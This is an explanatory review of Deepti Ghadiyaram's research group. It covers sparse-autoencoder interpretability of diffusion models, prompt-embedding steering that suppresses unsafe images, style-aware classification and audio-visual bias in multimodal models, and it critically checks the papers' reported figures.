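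To test whether matching parts helps people, the researchers hired 25 online workers to learn to tell pairs of similar birds apart. The workers studied pictures blurred everywhere except a highlighted region, then classified new birds. They got 80.5% right after seeing the new explanations, compared with 76.7% and 77.4% for two earlier methods. On pictures selected because the new method matched parts much better, the scores were 82.1%, 64.3% and 62.8%. This larger difference is good evidence that mismatched parts confuse people, but the first result is a better guide to how useful the method is in general, because the selection favoured the new method.

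This paper is the clearest sign that Ghadiyaram was interested in explaining models before she went to BU. The workshops she helped to organise also suggest this interest. Her CV lists workshops on responsible computer vision in 2021 and 2022, and on explainable AI for computer vision every year from 2022 to 2024. The call for papers for the 2022 responsible vision workshop, held at ECCV, a leading European conference, named three themes: fairness, interpretability and transparency, and privacy. The organisers asked, among other things, which tools could show why a model works better for some groups of people than for others.

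She co-organised CVPR's *The 2nd Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2023) with a group that included Ramaswamy from GeoDE, Filip Radenovic from the counterfactuals paper, and Sunnie Kim, who had led the Princeton replication. Organising a workshop takes less commitment than running a research programme, but she did it repeatedly, and with people whose research overlapped with hers. XAI4CV (2026) was the workshop's fifth edition.

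### Video generation at Runway

Far less is public about Ghadiyaram's work at Runway on the quality and safety of generative models. ML Anthology's partial list of her publications, *Ghadiyaram, Deepti*, includes one paper from 2024, on reducing bias in a text-to-image model by revising its prompts. That paper probably comes from her new job at BU, because Margrit Betke, the former co-director of AIR, was a co-author.

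Her tutorials give a better idea of her interests in this period. At CVPR (2024), she taught the last hour of a three-hour tutorial on video diffusion models. Her part was on evaluation and safety, including benchmarks, attacks on models, watermarks and copyright protection. Mike Zheng Shou, who had led the event boundary study, and his student Jay Zhangjie Wu covered how the models work and what people can do with them. Ghadiyaram also spoke at a CVPR (2025) tutorial on scaling up generative models for video, 3D scenes and simulated worlds.

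## How does her Boston University group look inside generative models?

Image generators sometimes turn a harmless prompt into an unsafe picture, and a tiny change to a prompt can produce a very different result. In *Revelio*, Kim and colleagues cite these unexplained behaviors as reasons to study how diffusion models work internally. They also hope that knowing where a model keeps each kind of visual information will help people control its output.

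Ghadiyaram's remark to IIIT-Hyderabad about understanding models' errors was short, and so are her other statements about her reasons for this work. Boston University's page *Deepti Ghadiyaram, PhD* lists "safe, interpretable, and robust computer vision systems" as her interest, and her own *Short bio* names reasoning, interpretability and computational efficiency. She does not seem to have given a public talk or interview that sets out wider views on AI safety.

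### How a k-sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a network's representation rarely has a single meaning. The same number might rise for fluffy dogs, for snow and for pictures taken from above. A k-sparse autoencoder (k-SAE) is a small network that tries to separate such meanings. It rewrites a model's features as a mixture of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the original features from that mixture. Researchers hope that each entry will be **monosemantic**, which means that it responds to one recognisable concept. The two steps are

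z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_pre

where x is the list of features and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. The encoder weights, W_enc, give every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, multiplies each remaining entry by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Nobody tells the k-SAE which concepts to look for.

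Suppose that a picture has the features (5, 1.5, 3), that b_pre is (1, 1, 1) and that b_enc is zero. Subtracting b_pre leaves (4, 0.5, 2). The dictionary has four entries: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies each entry by the features, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives scores of 4, 0.5, 2 and 1.9. With k = 2, only the 4 and the 2 survive. The decoder then computes

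4 · (1, 0, 0) + 2 · (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) = (5, 1, 3)

which is right except for the middle number. To find out what the first entry stands for, a researcher looks at the pictures that give it the highest scores. If they all show Samoyeds, the entry may stand for that breed, or for something that goes with it, such as white fur.

### What Revelio found in each layer

Kim and colleagues applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator. They gave it an empty prompt and real photographs with a little added noise, and recorded its features at several layers. For each layer and denoising timestep, they trained a separate k-SAE with k = 32 and 81,920 dictionary entries.

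On photographs of pets, entries from the bottleneck, the narrow middle of the network, tended to respond to animals in similar positions. Entries from a later layer, up_ft1, responded to particular breeds, such as the Keeshond, and those from the next layer responded to textures such as grass.

Because examples can be chosen to flatter a method, the team also trained a small classifier on each layer's features, without using the k-SAEs. The table shows its accuracy at timestep 25, when the pictures contain very little noise. Caltech-101 covers broad categories, such as elephants and sailing ships.

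| Layer, in order | Pet breeds | Aircraft models | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 69.97% | 51.76% | 87.59% |
| up_ft0 | 73.29% | 50.49% | 86.54% |
| up_ft1 | 88.61% | 65.07% | 87.72% |
| up_ft2 | 81.63% | 50.25% | 81.07% |

An outline is often enough to tell an elephant from a ship, and the bottleneck already contains outlines. Telling breeds or aircraft apart takes finer detail, which is easiest to read from up_ft1. The layer mattered more than the amount of noise. Increasing the timestep from 25 to 200 lowered up_ft1's accuracy on breeds to 86.89% and raised it on Caltech-101 to 89.22%.

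These results show that a layer contains the information, but not that the k-SAE has sorted it into separate concepts. To test that, the team took the 1,000 most active entries in each dictionary and found the ten pictures that activated each one most. They then calculated the standard deviation of those pictures' class numbers. An entry that responds to only one breed scores 0. The best average on pets was 8.59, in up_ft1. If the 37 breeds carry the numbers 1 to 37, an even random mix would score

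√((37² − 1) / 12) ≈ 10.7

so the average was only about a fifth lower than chance. Class numbers also make a poor ruler. Five pictures of breed 1 and five of breed 2 score 0.5, while five of breed 1 and five of breed 37 score 18, although both sets are equally mixed.

The k-SAEs did better on Caltech-101, where the best average was 8.17 and an even mix of 101 classes would score about 29. The team also used GPT-4o, a multimodal model, to judge the top pictures for 100 entries from each layer. It classified 47% of the up_ft1 entries and 25% of the bottleneck entries as fine-grained, though the researchers warn that its answers were noisy.

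Kim and colleagues report a speed-up of four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, over an earlier way of classifying pictures with a diffusion model. But by their own timings, their method is only about 185 times faster, taking 0.13 seconds per picture instead of 24. They also acknowledge that the earlier method needs no training.

The k-SAE experiments in *Revelio* used existing photographs and empty prompts, so they could only show how the model represents images it is given. They don't explain why a harmless prompt can lead to an unsafe picture.

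### Steering a picture through its prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, tried to prevent unsafe pictures rather than explain them. They also worked on a different part of the system. Before an image generator starts to remove noise, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, called a text embedding. The researchers trained a k-SAE on these embeddings instead of the image features in *Revelio*. They used it for **steering**, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it runs so as to strengthen or weaken a concept:

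x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

Here x is the embedding of the user's prompt, and x_C is the embedding of a phrase that names the concept, such as "winter". ENC is the encoder half of the k-SAE. The number λ sets the strength. A positive value adds the concept and a negative one removes it. The generator then uses x_steered in place of the original embedding. When the researchers added "winter" to a picture of a tree with a bench, the tree lost its leaves.

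The generator's weights stay the same, and one k-SAE can handle many concepts. The same k-SAE can also work with any generator that uses the same text encoder. But because the weights haven't changed, anyone who runs an open model can leave the steering out.

For the main safety test, Kim and Ghadiyaram used 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector counted how many of the resulting pictures contained nudity. They also tested their method on four collections of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The table compares their method with SAFREE and TraSCE, which also leave the generator unchanged, and with MACE, which retrains it.

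| Method | Nudity, user prompts | Nudity, prompts designed to defeat safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 87.05% |
| SAFREE | 1.45% | 33.52% |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.75% |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.68% |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.28% |

Steering removed nearly all the nudity that the detector could find. On user prompts, however, it beat TraSCE by about four pictures, and the k-SAE had been trained on those prompts. The other four collections are a fairer test because they were new to the k-SAE. MACE did better on those, though its pictures matched ordinary prompts less closely. The paper's headline improvement of 20.01% doesn't match its results, which show an average gap of about 29 percentage points from SAFREE and 1.5 from TraSCE.

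Violence was much harder to remove. With the best layer of the text encoder, another detector still found violence in 43.73% of pictures generated from prompts meant to produce it.

Steering had little effect on how good harmless pictures looked. Twenty-two volunteers compared 50 pairs and chose the steered picture 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%, though a standard statistical measure of realism became slightly worse. Steering added 0.14 seconds to the three seconds Stable Diffusion took to make a picture, whereas TraSCE took more than 15 seconds in total.

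For photographic styles, the researchers trained another k-SAE on about 4,000 prompts covering 40 styles. They used it to make a landscape more minimalist, zoom in on it or turn it black and white. With a k-SAE trained on the safety prompts, they turned a close-up of a dog into a full-body picture. They demonstrated style control only with example pictures and did not measure a success rate. Strong steering could also change unrelated details, such as the design of the bench in the winter scene.

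It is less clear how much the k-SAE contributes. Kim and Ghadiyaram describe their method as isolating monosemantic concepts, but they switch TopK off during steering because it discards useful information. Every entry with a positive score then contributes to the edit, which may therefore involve far more than a few recognisable concepts. They also tried adding λ · x_C directly to the prompt's embedding, without an autoencoder, and two similar shortcuts. They report that these simpler methods left unsafe content in place or spoiled the picture, but again they show only examples.

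### How reliable are sparse autoencoders?

A quantitative comparison would be useful because simple methods have done well against sparse autoencoders elsewhere. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, ordinary prompting worked better than sparse autoencoders. Researchers have also found that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn partly different dictionaries, so an entry may reflect one training run as much as the model under study. Neither *Revelio* nor *Concept Steerers* reports retraining a k-SAE to see whether the same entries reappear.

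Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two newer image generators for *D-Scope* and found another problem. An autoencoder can reconstruct a generator's features well, which is the main goal of training, yet leave researchers with few concepts to inspect. One reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the features while using only 1.5% of its dictionary. Kim and Ghadiyaram had tried to limit this problem by adding a training term that pushes idle entries back into use. *Revelio* reports purity only for the 1,000 most active of its 81,920 entries, so the usefulness of the rest is unknown.

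D-Scope also provides better evidence that single entries can control a picture. To turn a dress red, it selects the entry whose most typical image patches fit "red dress" better than "dress", then adds that entry to the model's features only within the outline of the dress. Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 such edits on three generators. They compared D-Scope with a reference method that works without an autoencoder. That method uses the difference between the model's features for the original picture and for a version made from an edited prompt.

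The best dictionaries achieved between 78% and 86% of the gain from the simpler reference method. But that method has to generate the edited version first, while D-Scope needs only a few words. The comparison may still be biased in D-Scope's favour, because the same image-and-text model both chooses its entries and scores the results. Choosing an entry that fits the words better made the requested change stronger, but it didn't consistently protect the rest of the picture. The pictures that activate an entry don't fully show what adding it will do.

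*Concept Steerers* passes a whole phrase through the k-SAE, so a user doesn't have to choose entries but also doesn't learn which ones carry the concept. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, presents a way to find them. The method outlines an object, such as a horse, in generated pictures and looks for entries that respond more strongly there than to other objects. It keeps the smallest set that lets a simple classifier recognise the horse almost as well as it would with the full dictionary. According to Baker, this takes roughly 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some alternatives, and the same entries work well for both adding and removing objects.

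### Using diffusion features to recognise style

The group has also studied diffusion features without using autoencoders. In *What's in a Latent?*, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) used these features to help a classifier handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures. For example, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may do badly on pencil sketches, even of the same objects. ML Anthology lists this paper and *Revelio* at ICCV 2025, a leading computer vision conference.

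Their method, GUIDE, clusters the training pictures by their diffusion features, without using style labels. The classifier receives each picture's ordinary features together with an adapted version of its cluster's average, which roughly indicates the picture's style. For a new picture, GUIDE uses the average of the nearest cluster.

Thomas and Ghadiyaram measured how well the clusters matched real differences in style, using a score from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, features from two diffusion models scored 0.85 and 0.82, while those from CLIP scored 0.54. They suggest that style stands out in diffusion features because the training does not reward grouping pictures by object. That is plausible, but the models also differed in design and training data.

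No single diffusion model was best at everything. On pictures from wildlife cameras, which differ mainly in location, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.55 and DiT, which has a different design, scored 0.22. With Stable Diffusion's features, GUIDE raised accuracy from 63.7% to 65.9% on average over five collections, and from 47.0% to 51.3% on the wildlife pictures. The paper's best average, 66.3%, comes from picking the better of the two diffusion models for each collection. Thomas and Ghadiyaram also chose the number of clusters by accuracy on the test pictures, so all these gains are probably somewhat too high.

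### When sound and picture disagree

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal models that take in video, sound and text. They collected 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the sound, then made a second version of each with the wrong soundtrack. A video of a church bell, for example, might have the sound of a dog barking. For each clip, they asked the models what they could see and, separately, what they could hear.

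Swapping the soundtrack barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on questions about the picture, which stayed at about 94%, but cut its accuracy on questions about sound from 59.19% to 4.04%. This suggests that the model had mostly been inferring the sound from the picture. Putting a false caption before the question also cut the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on visual questions from 76.68% to 37.81%.

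The team also examined attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes at each step of the computation. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 81.29% of the attention went to text. This fits the caption result but is weaker evidence, since a large share of attention doesn't prove that the text changed the answer.

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on 13,277 clips, most of them with swapped soundtracks. Its accuracy on sound in mismatched clips rose from 25.16% to 79.79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger general model without this training, scored 24.95%. The retrained model also improved by about five to eight points on a separate test of whether models report sounds or objects that aren't there, which is stronger evidence that the training carried over to other tasks.

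After the training, accuracy on sound was still only 28.63% with a false caption, and a long stretch of irrelevant text reduced it more than before. But when the screen was black, accuracy on visual questions fell from 45.28% to 8.51%. The researchers count this as progress, because a model given no visual information should not be able to name the object.
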